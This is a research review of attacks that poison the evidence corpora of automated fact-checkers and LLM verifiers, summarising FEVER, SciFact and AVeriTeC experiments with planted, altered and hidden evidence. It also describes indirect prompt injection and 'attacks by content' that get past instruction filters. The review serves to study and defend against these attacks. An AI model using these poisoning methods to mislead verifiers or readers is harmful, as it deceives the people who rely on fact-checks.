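# Poisoning the evidence that retrieval-based fact-checkers rely on

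## How retrieval-based fact-checkers work and where planted documents enter

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims, usually by finding relevant documents and comparing the claim with them. Developers mostly intend it for journalists and content moderators, because far more claims circulate than people can check by hand. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to fool such systems, divides the work into four stages: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. A planted document is a false document that an attacker adds to the material the system searches. It does its damage during evidence retrieval and verdict prediction.

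The evidence corpus is the collection of documents that the system searches. It can be closed, like a frozen copy of Wikipedia, or drawn from the open web. The retriever ranks the documents by relevance to the claim and passes the top few to the verifier, which returns a verdict. In most systems the verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". (People also use "verifier" loosely for the whole system.) A verdict describes how the claim relates to the corpus, which doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) avoided the labels "true" and "false" in *FEVER*, the paper behind the dataset of that name, because their corpus was Wikipedia and they did not think it the only source worth consulting. So if the corpus contains a false document, a verifier that reads it and returns "refuted" may be working as designed.

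### One claim, from query to verdict

One claim in FEVER is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To confirm it from Wikipedia, a system must combine two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives that county's rank by population.

The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built uses the claim itself as the search query. A retriever scores Wikipedia pages by the words they share with the claim and keeps the five highest-scoring pages. The system then scores the sentences on those pages in the same way and keeps five. Finally, the verifier, a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, labels the claim using only those five sentences. The number of items kept at each step is called k, and the items kept are called the top-k.

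These cuts lose much of the evidence. For claims that need evidence, the top-ranked page contained everything necessary 25% of the time, the top five pages 55%, and the top hundred 87%. Keeping only five sentences from the top five pages lowered their figure from 55% to 44%. The complete system chose the right label for 51% of test claims, but for only 32% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Newer systems do much better, but their verifiers still see only a small part of the evidence store. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), the verifier reads at most eight passages from a store of some twenty million.

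Now suppose an attacker adds an invented page that places the riots in a different county. The page shares most of the claim's words, so it has a fair chance of entering the top five. The verifier may then accept it as evidence and answer "refuted". The page may instead push one of the two genuine pages out of the top five, leaving incomplete evidence for which the correct answer is "not enough information". Either can happen even if genuine pages outnumber planted ones in the corpus.

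### The benchmarks

Nearly all laboratory work on planted documents uses one of four datasets, and they differ in ways that matter for reading the results.

| Benchmark | Claims | Origin of the claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445 | Annotators wrote and altered claims from Wikipedia sentences | Introductory sections of Wikipedia pages |
| SciFact | 1,409 | Experts wrote them | 5,183 abstracts of research papers |
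| COVID-Fact | 4,086 | 1,296 from a Reddit forum, 2,790 false variants made automatically | Documents linked in the posts, and Google results |
| AVeriTeC | 5,783 | Published fact-checks of real claims | Web pages |

FEVER is the largest of these datasets and the least realistic. Its claims average about nine words and come from altering sentences in the corpus, so good evidence nearly always exists for the claims labelled supported or refuted. About 12% of its claims need evidence from more than one page. SciFact and COVID-Fact, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, cover specialist subjects and use much smaller collections, where a single added document makes up a larger share.

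*AVeriTeC* is the dataset closest to fact-checkers' everyday work. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and had annotators break the evidence for each into questions and answers with web sources. They limited the evidence to pages published before the claim, as far as Google's dating of pages allowed, and added a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Most of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick false claims to check, so an attacker who wants a false claim to pass as true has plenty of targets.

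*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that added 1,215 newer claims and supplied a stored set of web documents for each claim, 955 on average, so that entrants did not have to pay for searches. The organisers filled these stores with Google results, including results for decoy queries that bring in plausible but irrelevant pages. Three of the teams that described their systems searched Google live instead. The competition's score counts a correct verdict only if its evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence. The winner scored 63% and the baseline 11%. The 2025 edition replaced the evidence measure with one that uses a language model (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025), so scores from the two years are not comparable.

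A stored corpus makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but a researcher who adds a false page to an AVeriTeC store does not have to get a search engine to index the page and rank it above the rest of the web. Results from such stores therefore measure only what happens after those steps.

### How retrievers choose

Sparse retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the query. TF-IDF, the older formula, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the rarer it is in the corpus. BM25 does the same, but gives diminishing credit for repetition and corrects for length so that long documents don't rank higher merely because they contain more words. Both can miss relevant passages that share few words with the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, for which the system needs three passages, stating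 that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The last shares only the word "France" with the claim and could easily rank below hundreds of irrelevant texts.

Dense retrieval tries to compare texts by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding (768 numbers in the encoder that Pavlíček and colleagues use), so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The retriever then ranks documents by how closely their embeddings align with the claim's. Dense retrieval can match "physician" to "doctor", which sparse retrieval cannot, but it does not always perform better. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two best systems of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, both built on embeddings, with TF-IDF, a plain word-matching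 method. On SciFact, the competition's winner retrieved 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, and TF-IDF retrieved 22%. On AVeriTeC, where the measure of matching was looser, TF-IDF scored 13% and the two systems about 8% each.

Hybrid retrieval runs both kinds of retriever and merges their rankings. A common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for each list it appears in, where r is its position counted from zero, and adds up the points. This favours passages that appear in both lists quite strongly. If each list holds forty passages, a passage that comes last in both scores 2/99, about 0.020, while a passage that comes first in one and is missing from the other scores 1/60, about 0.017. An attacker's text that appears in only one list therefore ranks below every text that appears in both.

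Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the claim and one candidate passage together, which the encoder does not do, and scores the passage's relevance. It is too slow to run over a whole corpus, so it reorders only the few dozen candidates found by the fast search. A planted document then has to rank well in both stages, which measure relevance differently. But neither stage checks whether a passage is true, so a fluent false statement about exactly the right subject can still rank highly.

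Agentic verifiers split the claim into questions, search for each, and decide from the results whether to search again. FIRE and DEFAME, two systems from 2025, are examples, and DEFAME also handles images. On the Acme claim, such a system asks who founded Acme, finds the answer "Mira" in a passage, and then asks where Mira was born. Each question is another query that can retrieve a false document, and a wrong founder's name at the start sends every later search after the wrong person. In one of the procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues test, the program confirms that the quotation behind each answer appears in the source before it moves on. This guards against quotations the model invents, but not against sources that are themselves invented. In their clean tests, the step-by-step procedures used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

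### Two conditions for a flipped verdict

For a planted document to change a verdict, the retriever must place it among the texts that the system reads, and the verdict must change once the system has read it. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(flip) = P(retrieved) × P(flip, given retrieved)

If an attacker writes one false document for each of 200 claims and 120 of them reach the top five, P(retrieved) is 0.6. If the verdict then goes the attacker's way for 60 of those 120, the probability of a flip given retrieval is 0.5, and the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 60 flips in 200 attempts. A defence that made the verifier half as likely to accept the document would reduce this rate to 0.15, as would one that halved the number of planted documents that reach the top five. A system that always retrieves the document and accepts it three times in ten would also have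 a rate of 0.3 but would need a different fix, so the overall rate alone is not enough to choose a defence.

Experiments with honest evidence support treating retrieval and verification as separate steps. Pavlíček and colleagues first ran their claims against tiny stores in which almost any search would succeed. Their simplest hybrid system wrongly labelled 34 claims "not enough information", although the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's own consistency rules overturned. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to the full collections. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Both groups can be right, since the balance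 between retrieval and verification errors depends on how hard the evidence is to find. Neither group planted false documents, but it is safe to infer that the same two steps determine their effect.

The two probabilities also depend on what other documents are available. P(retrieved) is higher in a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable content. The conditional probability is presumably lower if a genuine page that contradicts the false one is retrieved with it. It is rarely zero, because verifiers are sensitive even to honest but unhelpful text. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues found that language models did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

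Several measures in this literature correspond to parts of the product and are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of targeted claims for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, so it estimates P(flip). The system fail rate counts any wrong verdict under attack, and means little without the error rate before the attack, which is high for real-world claims. The successful injection rate is the share of planted documents among everything retrieved, which is not the same as P(retrieved). If the system retrieves five documents per claim, an injection rate of 20% may mean that it retrieved one planted document for every claim, or five for one claim in five and none for the rest.

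Poison rate, the number of planted documents as a share of some total, also depends on which total is used. An attack that plants one false page can have a poison rate of 20% measured against a top-five list, about 0.1% against an average AVeriTeC store, or 0.000005% against a collection of twenty million passages.

### What the attacker can do and know

Experiments on planted documents make different assumptions about the attacker, and much of the disagreement between their results comes from there.

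Anyone can add a page to the web. Replacing or editing a genuine document is harder, since it takes something like control of the site or a Wikipedia edit that nobody reverts, but it is more effective because it also removes true evidence. Some of the attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues add nothing false. They delete the key sentence from a genuine text, or paraphrase around it, so that the system returns "not enough information". Another assumption to look for is therefore whether the attacker wants one particular verdict or any wrong one.

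Attackers also differ in their access to the system. In a white-box attack the attacker can see the system's internals, and in a black-box attack they cannot. An attacker may have different access to the retriever and the verifier. Of the evidence attacks that Liu and colleagues tabulate, three have been tried with white-box access to the retriever and none with white-box access to the verifier. White-box access to a retriever is plausible because several AVeriTeC entrants used encoders that anyone can download, and an attacker who guesses the right one can test attacks on a private copy. Some attackers may also read the justifications that a system publishes with its verdicts and write documents to answer them.

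The claim, or a question derived from it, serves as the search query, so an attacker who knows its exact wording can write a document that matches it closely. Most experiments assume the attacker knows the wording. This is realistic when the attacker is also the person spreading the claim, who can post both a rumour and the pages that support it. It is much less realistic when the attacker knows only the topic, such as a vaccine, and wants to mislead people whatever they ask about it. The documents must then match many phrasings, and P(retrieved) should drop.

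### Neighbouring attacks, and why false content is enough

Evidence poisoning differs from poisoning training data and from rewording the claim. Poisoned training data changes what a model learns, and deleting the data afterwards does not undo the damage. A planted document has an effect only when a system retrieves it, and deleting it from the corpus ends the attack. Rewording changes the claim with typos, paraphrases or slang and leaves the corpus alone. Attacks on the claim are better studied. Of the 53 attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 38 target the claim and 13 the evidence, and published defences address only two of those 13. Rewording can also hurt retrieval. In one experiment they cite, turning FEVER claims into casual speech cut the share of correct pages that a retriever found from 90% to 72%.

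The attack that security researchers have worried about most is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page, for instance to disregard the user and transfer money, and hopes that an AI agent reading the page will obey it. The usual defence is to train models or filters to spot commands in retrieved text.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attack does not need to contain a command. He compares two web pages that sell airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other says that buyers will get 90% of the price back after three days. A filter can catch the first because it contains an order. The second contains only information, and it is an attack only if the refund is a lie. Inspecting the sentence will not reveal the lie, because true and false statements look alike on the surface and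 language models can imitate the style of reliable sources. Designers also can't simply make agents harder to convince. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug", since an agent that ignores what it reads is useless for research. The only way to tell whether the statement is true is to look for other evidence about it and its source.

To test this, he wrote 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, health, law, politics and worthless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document and a model had to decide whether to include it in a summary. The 19 models, from 2025 and earlier, included 62–98% of the documents, with an average of 89%. Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered the range to 3–77%, and also adding a critical note on the source lowered it to 0–32%.

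Those rates need some discounting because the scenarios start with the document already retrieved, so they measure only what happens after retrieval. They also include only misleading documents, and a model that relays 98% of those may relay everything. A model can also include a document in a summary without changing a verdict because of it. Schlichtkrull supplied the correct refutations, so the test does not show that a fact-checker would have found them. Still, the argument about filters does not depend on these rates, and I know of no reply to it in the literature on instruction filters. Some designers of those filters explicitly leave such attacks out of scope.

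His remedy is to protect agents with automated fact-checking, though he acknowledges its limits. The best systems of the time correctly verified 60 to 65% of real-world claims, and an attacker can also target the sources that the fact-checker consults. As evidence of this second problem, he cites Du, Bosselut and Manning, who found in 2022 that fact-verification models became less accurate when machine-written articles were added to their evidence.

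## Experiments that add fabricated articles to the evidence of fact-verification models

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) ran the experiment that Schlichtkrull cites against his own remedy. They took FEVER claims that annotators had labelled "refuted" or "not enough information", generated false articles supporting each one, and measured how often a system still gave the right label. They generated ten articles per claim with GROVER, a billion-parameter language model from 2019 that writes a news-style article to fit a given title, using the claim as the title. They then split the articles into paragraphs to match the FEVER corpus, which holds only the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. This added 995,829 planted documents to the 5,416,537 genuine ones, so planted documents made up 15.5% of the combined corpus,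 or roughly 75 per claim.

The attacks targeted three systems that ranked high on FEVER's public leaderboard. All three look up Wikipedia pages by the names in the claim, select up to five sentences from those pages and use them to label the claim. KGAT connects the sentences in a network and compares them with one another before labeling the claim. CorefBERT has the same design but starts from a language model that is better at identifying which person or thing a word refers to. MLA has a stronger sentence retriever, which its developers trained to reject sentences that come from the right page but are irrelevant to the claim.

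| System | Claims | Genuine evidence | Fabricated articles added | Only fabricated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.03% | 39.63% | 27.09% |
| | Not enough information | 72.07% | 17.54% | 15.26% |
| | Both | 73.05% | 28.59% | 21.18% |
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.50% | 42.45% | 31.47% |
| | Not enough information | 69.01% | 15.59% | 15.38% |
| | Both | 70.76% | 29.02% | 23.43% |
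| MLA | Refuted | 78.71% | 71.84% | 29.76% |
| | Not enough information | 73.13% | 31.87% | 28.33% |
| | Both | 75.92% | 51.86% | 29.05% |

CorefBERT and KGAT lost more than 40 points and MLA lost 24. Du and colleagues found that most of CorefBERT's changed verdicts had become "supported", the label that the articles argued for, and that changes in other directions were rare.

### How much of the damage the false content did

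A planted sentence can do harm just by taking one of the five places from a genuine sentence. To measure that effect alone, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences KGAT had retrieved with random sentences from the genuine corpus. The loss shrank from 30.05 points to 6.63 on refuted claims and from 53.42 to 7.73 on claims without evidence. So the missing genuine evidence accounts for about seven points of each loss, and the content of the planted sentences accounts for the rest.

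They also tested whether ordinary web text on the same subjects would do as much harm. Using MediaCloud, a tool for analysing online news, they collected 74 million documents published since January 2018 that shared keywords with the claims, and added these instead of the GROVER articles. KGAT's accuracy fell only from 70.76% to 67.10%, and CorefBERT's from 73.05% to 70.44%. The news collection was about 75 times the size of the GROVER collection, and 99% of claims retrieved at least one document from it, against 87% for GROVER. But its sentences were selected less often in the next step, at a rate of 17% against 65% for GROVER. Even when all the selected sentences came from the news collection, accuracy fell less than it did with GROVER's text.

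The comparison doesn't quite support Du and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic disinformation deceives these systems more than false content written by people. Nobody selected the news articles for being false, and, as Du and colleagues partly concede, few reporters have taken a position on the kinds of details FEVER claims cover, such as the year a wrestling event began. The comparison does show that a large volume of loosely related text has little effect and that text aimed at one claim has a large effect. A person who wrote ten articles for each claim might deceive the systems as well as GROVER does, though more slowly.

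In the test shown in the table's last column, the systems could retrieve only GROVER's text. Accuracy still did not reach zero, and in every system it was higher for refuted claims than for claims without evidence. Du and colleagues suggest that GROVER's articles may have supported the refuted claims less convincingly, or that the verifiers' language models may have learned facts in training that made them less likely to accept claims contradicting those facts. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

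MLA held up much better than the other models, and Du and colleagues traced the reason by swapping retrievers and verifiers between MLA and KGAT. Planted sentences made up 50.1% of what MLA's sentence retriever selected and 62.5% of what KGAT's selected. With MLA's retriever, KGAT's verifier rose from 42% to 50% accuracy on refuted claims. With KGAT's retriever, MLA's verifier fell from 72% to 23%, well below the 42% that KGAT's verifier reached with the same sentences. MLA's resistance on refuted claims therefore depended on its retriever. On claims without evidence, MLA's verifier stayed above 30% with either retriever, so its resistance there came from the verifier.

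The drop to 23% also complicates the product of two probabilities from the previous section. Du and colleagues think that a verifier learns during training what its own retriever's output looks like and performs badly on anything else. If so, the chance that a planted document flips the verdict once retrieved depends on the retriever as well as the verifier, so changing the retriever can alter both probabilities.

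### Why claims without evidence fell furthest

In all three systems, performance dropped most on claims labelled "not enough information". The retrievers selected planted sentences at about the same rate for these claims as for refuted ones, so the difference arose after retrieval. A refuted claim has at least one genuine sentence in the corpus that contradicts it, and if the retriever finds that sentence, the verifier can weigh it against the planted text. The corpus has no such sentence for a claim without evidence, a situation Du and colleagues compare to a data void.

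On claims without evidence, KGAT scored 15.59% with the genuine corpus present and 15.38% with it removed, so five million genuine documents gave it practically no protection. On refuted claims, KGAT scored 11 points higher with the genuine corpus than without it, and MLA scored 42 points higher.

Part of the fall comes from how FEVER defines its labels, though. FEVER labels the claim that the actress Tilda Swinton is a vegan as lacking evidence because Wikipedia does not settle it. Once an attacker adds a page stating that she is a vegan, "supported" becomes the correct label under FEVER's own rule. For such claims, the lost points reflect corruption of the corpus more than mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, though a reader who relies on the verdict is misled either way. For refuted claims, the added pages make the corpus contradict itself, and FEVER, unlike AVeriTeC, has no label for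 conflicting evidence.

### Whether people would notice

Du and colleagues took 1,000 of the claims, half refuted and half without evidence, showed three crowd workers five retrieved sentences for each, and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers caught 23.6% of the machine-written sentences (the recall), and 48.6% of the sentences they flagged were machine-written (the precision). Flagging sentences at random would give a precision equal to the share of machine-written sentences shown. That share was between 50% and 63% in the evidence that the systems retrieved, so if the workers saw a similar mix, they did no better than chance.

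For a fact-checker, whether a sentence is believable matters more than whether a machine wrote it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 generate evidence for false claims and revise it over several rounds until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. Domain experts gave this evidence an average credibility rating of 3.79 on a five-point scale and judged 89.5% of the items credible. In both studies, people judged only the text. A professional would also look at the site that published it, so the figures probably better reflect what a hurried reader would accept than what a newsroom would.

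### Smaller collections: SciFact and COVID-Fact

SciFact was a tougher test in one respect, because the planted texts had to rank high enough to be retrieved. Two of the three systems find abstracts by TF-IDF and the third by comparing word embeddings. Du and colleagues used 300 claims and generated articles in the style of a medical news site. GROVER handled science badly, and one of its passages on diabetes in India cites a "cone-by-one" survey and a figure of minus 9,145 trillion. The systems retrieved such text anyway. On the score for finding the right abstract and labelling it correctly, VeriSci fell from 51.03 to 25.57, SciKGAT from 58.04 to 37.46 and ParagraphJoint from 55.52 to 41.31.

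Two features of the design make these falls look larger than they might be elsewhere. The score counts only abstracts that the annotators marked as evidence, so a system loses points for picking a planted text even if its verdict on the genuine abstracts is right. The attack also added 21,963 documents to a collection of 5,183, so planted texts made up 81% of the combined corpus. No attacker could reach that share across the medical literature, although one might on a narrow topic that few papers cover.

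Du and colleagues attacked the baseline system of the COVID-Fact dataset on the 271 refuted claims in the test set. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.4%, so it got 39 more claims wrong. About two thirds of the test claims are refuted, and a system that ignored the evidence and guessed labels in that proportion would get 67.6% of the refuted claims right. The planted articles therefore removed nearly all the accuracy the system had gained by reading evidence. The system normally finds its documents through Google, but Du and colleagues added the 2,709 planted texts directly to its collection beside 1,003 search results, so the experiment doesn't test whether Google would have returned them.

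### Altering articles that are already in the corpus

Wikipedia lets anyone edit existing pages, so Du and colleagues also tried inserting a false sentence, a paraphrase of the claim, into genuine articles on the claim's subject. CorefBERT fell to 32.62%, KGAT to 37.22% and MLA to 52.72%, close to the effect of adding ten fabricated articles per claim.

For comparison, they inserted garbled versions of the claim, made by automatically changing numbers, swapping words for their opposites and replacing names with similar ones. For a claim about the release date of Damon Albarn's debut album, the garbled sentence gave "Matt Coldplay" an album released in the year 202. Such a sentence supports nothing, and a person would ignore it. CorefBERT still lost 19 points with the garbled sentences and 40 with the paraphrases, while KGAT lost 28 and 34. On claims without evidence, KGAT did worse with the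 garbled sentences than with the paraphrases. KGAT seems to have responded largely to how much a sentence looked like the claim, and only partly to what it asserted. This weakens the case that false evidence persuaded the verifiers, at least for KGAT. The earlier control doesn't rule this out, because its random sentences did not resemble the claim.

### Hiding true evidence and planting false evidence

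Du and colleagues only added falsehoods. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) also studied attackers who hide true evidence. They drew the distinction between planting and hiding evidence from cases on Wikipedia. Political staff have hidden evidence by deleting scandals from politicians' pages, and someone planted evidence by changing the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

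They tested both kinds of attack on FEVER, mainly against KGAT, and changed or added at most five sentences per claim. To hide evidence, they swapped words for near equivalents, inserted invisible characters that prevent the model from recognising a word, reworded a sentence so that it stayed true but lost the crucial fact, or replaced it with a different sentence on a related subject. To plant evidence, they either rewrote a genuine sentence to agree with the false claim or generated new sentences supporting it, then used their own verifier to pick the most convincing results.

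| Change to the corpus | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Hiding: words swapped in context | 50.7% | 59.7% | – |
| Hiding: look-alike characters | 39.6% | 50.3% | – |
| Hiding: key fact left out of a paraphrase | 51.0% | 54.3% | – |
| Hiding: different sentence substituted | 29.9% | 46.8% | – |
| Planting: genuine sentence rewritten to agree with the claim | – | 38.4% | – |
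| Planting: new supporting sentences | – | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Planting: the GROVER articles of Du and colleagues | – | 42.4% | 15.5% |

Of the verdicts changed by the hiding edits in the table, 69% to 88% became "not enough information", compared with almost none of those changed by planting. Hiding did more damage to true claims, so it would suit an attacker who wants people to doubt something true, while planting did more damage to false claims and would suit one who wants a false claim to pass. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted only two sentences per claim and matched the result that Du and colleagues got on refuted claims with ten articles. GROVER's articles were still much more effective on claims without evidence.

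Hiding evidence, however, worked only when the attacker could replace the original sentence. Look-alike characters lowered accuracy on supported claims to 39.7% when the altered sentence replaced the original, but accuracy was 88.3%, almost what it had been before the attack, when the altered sentence was added next to it. A hiding edit makes a sentence less relevant to the claim, so the retriever ranks the altered copy low and still passes on the original. Drawing on several independent sources, as Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend, therefore gives a fact-checker some protection, because attackers can't hide the contents of a source they can't edit. They add that this limit holds for the attacks they tried and may not hold for later ones.

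The attack worked almost as well when the genuine sentence stayed in the corpus. Accuracy on refuted claims fell to 51.2% in that case, compared with 49.2% when the rewritten sentence replaced the genuine one. (Both figures exclude the extra step of picking the best result.) A retriever ranks a planted sentence highly because it closely matches the claim. The genuine sentence that refutes the claim may well be among the five retrieved sentences too, but the verifier still often answers "supported". Even a single planted sentence was often enough to mislead it.

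### Why true claims were harder to overturn

Du and colleagues left supported claims out of their main experiment because they could not get the attack to work on them. To generate an article against a true claim, GROVER needed a false counterclaim as the title. A program produced these counterclaims, but they were often useless. For example, it changed "Potter" to "bee" in the claim that Ron Weasley is part of the Harry Potter series. Adding the resulting articles raised KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 86.2% to 87.5%. When Du and colleagues wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 claims, accuracy still rose, from 92% to 93%. GROVER's articles often reverted to true information. Given the counterclaim that the singer Bessie Smith was a vegetarian, for example, GROVER generated an article about a member of a choir.

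Abdelnabi and Fritz tried again with 150 true claims, handwritten counterclaims, and a different generator that they had trained on FEVER's evidence. This time adding the planted sentences lowered accuracy slightly. In a further test, they removed the genuine evidence without replacing it. KGAT still labelled 42.0% of the claims "supported", and 86.4% of the changed verdicts were "not enough information". Adding the planted sentences then raised the share labelled "supported" to 52.6%, although these sentences were meant to refute the claims. Some of them supported the claims instead. For example, when asked for a film with negative reviews, the generator produced one with "generally positive reviews". Only 38.4% of the changed verdicts were now "not enough information", so roughly three in five had become "refuted". Planted text could therefore lead KGAT to refute a true claim, but it did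 so unreliably and with the genuine evidence removed.

In more telling cases, the planted text did contradict the claim, but the verdict did not change. For example, the verifier checked the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food* against the genuine sentence and three planted ones that credited Columbia Pictures, each with a different release date. Its verdict was still "supported", and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

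Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier withstands planted evidence against true claims because of the same flaw that makes it accept false ones. They call this flaw "Only Finding Waldo". On their reading, the verifier searches the evidence for any sentence that agrees with the claim and answers "supported" when it finds one, regardless of the other evidence. It would therefore keep supporting a true claim when three planted sentences contradict it, and would support a false claim when a planted sentence agrees with it, even if the genuine evidence refutes it. FEVER's training data would teach this habit, since it contains no claims with contradictory evidence.

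The explanation has the advantage of accounting for both results with one rule. But Abdelnabi and Fritz offer it as a plausible reading and did not test it directly, for instance by training a verifier on contradictory evidence to see whether the pattern disappears. Other causes could contribute. Some of their counterclaims are compatible with the original claim (an actor can also be a singer), and a verifier might give less weight to evidence for Columbia because it already associates Fox 2000 with the film.

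### Assumptions that favoured the attacker

All of these attacks start from the exact wording of the claim. Du and colleagues recognised this problem and found that GROVER had copied the claim into the article for about 20% of claims, which the systems got wrong more often than the others. Copied claims can therefore account for at most about 20 points of each system's total loss, so CorefBERT and KGAT must have lost more than 20 points on articles that did not copy the claim. Copying might explain most of MLA's 24-point loss.

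Abdelnabi and Fritz tested whether their attacks depended on a claim's exact wording by rewording the claims and leaving the planted sentences unchanged. When they had made the planted sentences by rewriting genuine ones, accuracy on refuted claims was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with the new wording. When they had generated new sentences, it was 44.1% and 41.3%. The attacks therefore did not depend on exact phrasing, but the reworded claims kept every name and nearly all of the original meaning, so the test does not cover an attacker who knows only the general subject. Knowledge of the system also mattered little. Accuracy on supported claims was 43.1% when Abdelnabi and Fritz built their look-alike character attack around a weaker retriever of a different design, and 39.6% when they used the victim's own.

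A more serious gap is in document retrieval. The FEVER systems find pages by sending the names in a claim to Wikipedia's search service, which can't return an article that was never published there. Du and colleagues therefore treated a planted article as retrieved for a claim if its keywords led to the same Wikipedia pages as the claim's. In effect, they assumed that an attacker could publish the article under a suitable title and that the search would find it. Their FEVER results are best read as a test of the steps from sentence selection onwards.

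FEVER also makes the attack easier because many of its claims have only one or two sentences of genuine evidence, which a couple of planted sentences can outnumber. Disputed public claims usually get more coverage than that.

### Verifiers built on large language models

The verifiers in both studies were pre-2023 classifiers trained on FEVER's claims and evidence. Many current systems instead give the evidence to a general-purpose language model and ask for a verdict. Several recent experiments indicate which of the earlier findings also hold for these systems.

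In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small language models the text of professional fact-checks, with the sentences that revealed the verdict removed, and then damaged that text in several ways. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict, "refuted", for 80% with the text intact. This fell to 56% when Shah deleted some of the sentences closest to the claim, and to 22% when she altered the facts in those sentences. The true gap between deletion and alteration is probably wider, because the experiment counts "not enough evidence" as an error, though that answer is arguably right when the key evidence has been deleted. All the scored claims were false, so the test doesn't show how true claims would fare, and the altered sentences replaced the genuine ones instead of appearing alongside them.

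Altered genuine documents also do the most damage to larger models. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The models chose among six labels, five on a scale from "true" to "false" and one for "uncertain", and were right for about half the claims on clean evidence. When all three documents were replaced, average accuracy was 9.2% with real documents whose key facts had been changed, 11.6% and 12.2% with two kinds of invented text, and 14.6% with documents containing instructions to ignore other evidence. This agrees with Abdelnabi and Fritz's finding that a rewritten genuine sentence works at least as well as a new one.

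Results are more mixed when true evidence remains. When one of the three documents was replaced by an invented passage, GPT-5.4's accuracy at judging the claim in a single step fell only from 50.2% to 46.2%. It fell to 38.7% when the replacement was an altered real document. Both drops are far smaller than those of the FEVER systems. But when GPT-5.4 built arguments for and against the claim before deciding, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 27.3% with the invented passage and to 9.2% with the altered document. Much of that last fall came from near misses, such as "mostly false" for "false", and a score that gives partial credit for these fell from 82.5 to 61.4. Wang and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, newer models clearly do take account of contrary evidence in some arrangements, as Schlichtkrull's summaries also suggested. The tendency to accept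 a claim if any evidence agrees with it may be mostly limited to classifiers trained on FEVER. However, *Fact2Fiction* (2025) reports a successful attack designed for agentic verifiers.

The quality of the planted text matters more than it did. Wan and colleagues asked language models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5, with and without fabricated evidence. On subtly distorted news stories, GPT-5's average was 1.94 with no evidence and 1.72 with evidence generated by an earlier, simpler method, so crude fabrication slightly lowered belief. With the refined evidence that the experts had found credible, the average rose to 3.91. GROVER's garbled diabetes statistics would probably not persuade such a model, but attackers today have better tools. The models in this test saw no opposing evidence, and they may have known nothing about the recent stories that were distorted. Some rise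 in belief is reasonable in that case, and the figure is more comparable to results on FEVER's claims without evidence than to results on its refuted claims.

Newer generators have also made it possible to attack true claims, which Du and colleagues could not do. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, used Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to generate evidence against true claims as well as for false ones. For a true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay sick leave, it produced five fluent sentences, each casting doubt on the claim from a different angle. Their results aren't comparable to those of Du and colleagues, though, because they added the fabricated sentences only to a classifier's training evidence and tested it on clean evidence. They report that the classifier lost up to 47% of its original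 score, but this is little evidence of whether a verifier would be misled by such sentences when it retrieved them.

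## Experiments that inject misinformation into open-domain question answering

In open-domain question answering, a system answers a factual question by searching a large collection of documents. A retriever selects the top-k passages, and a second model, the reader, uses them to write a short answer. The task is the closest one to fact verification because the retriever does the same job in both, though a verifier chooses a label instead of writing an answer. Researchers usually score readers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches an accepted answer word for word.

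Of the findings from question answering, those about retrieval apply best to fact-checking, though a claim is probably easier to attack than a question. The question "Where was Barack Obama born?" matches a page that names Hawaii and a page that names Kenya about equally well. The claim that Obama was born in Kenya already contains the false answer, so a planted document that repeats the claim should match it better than a genuine page that contradicts it.

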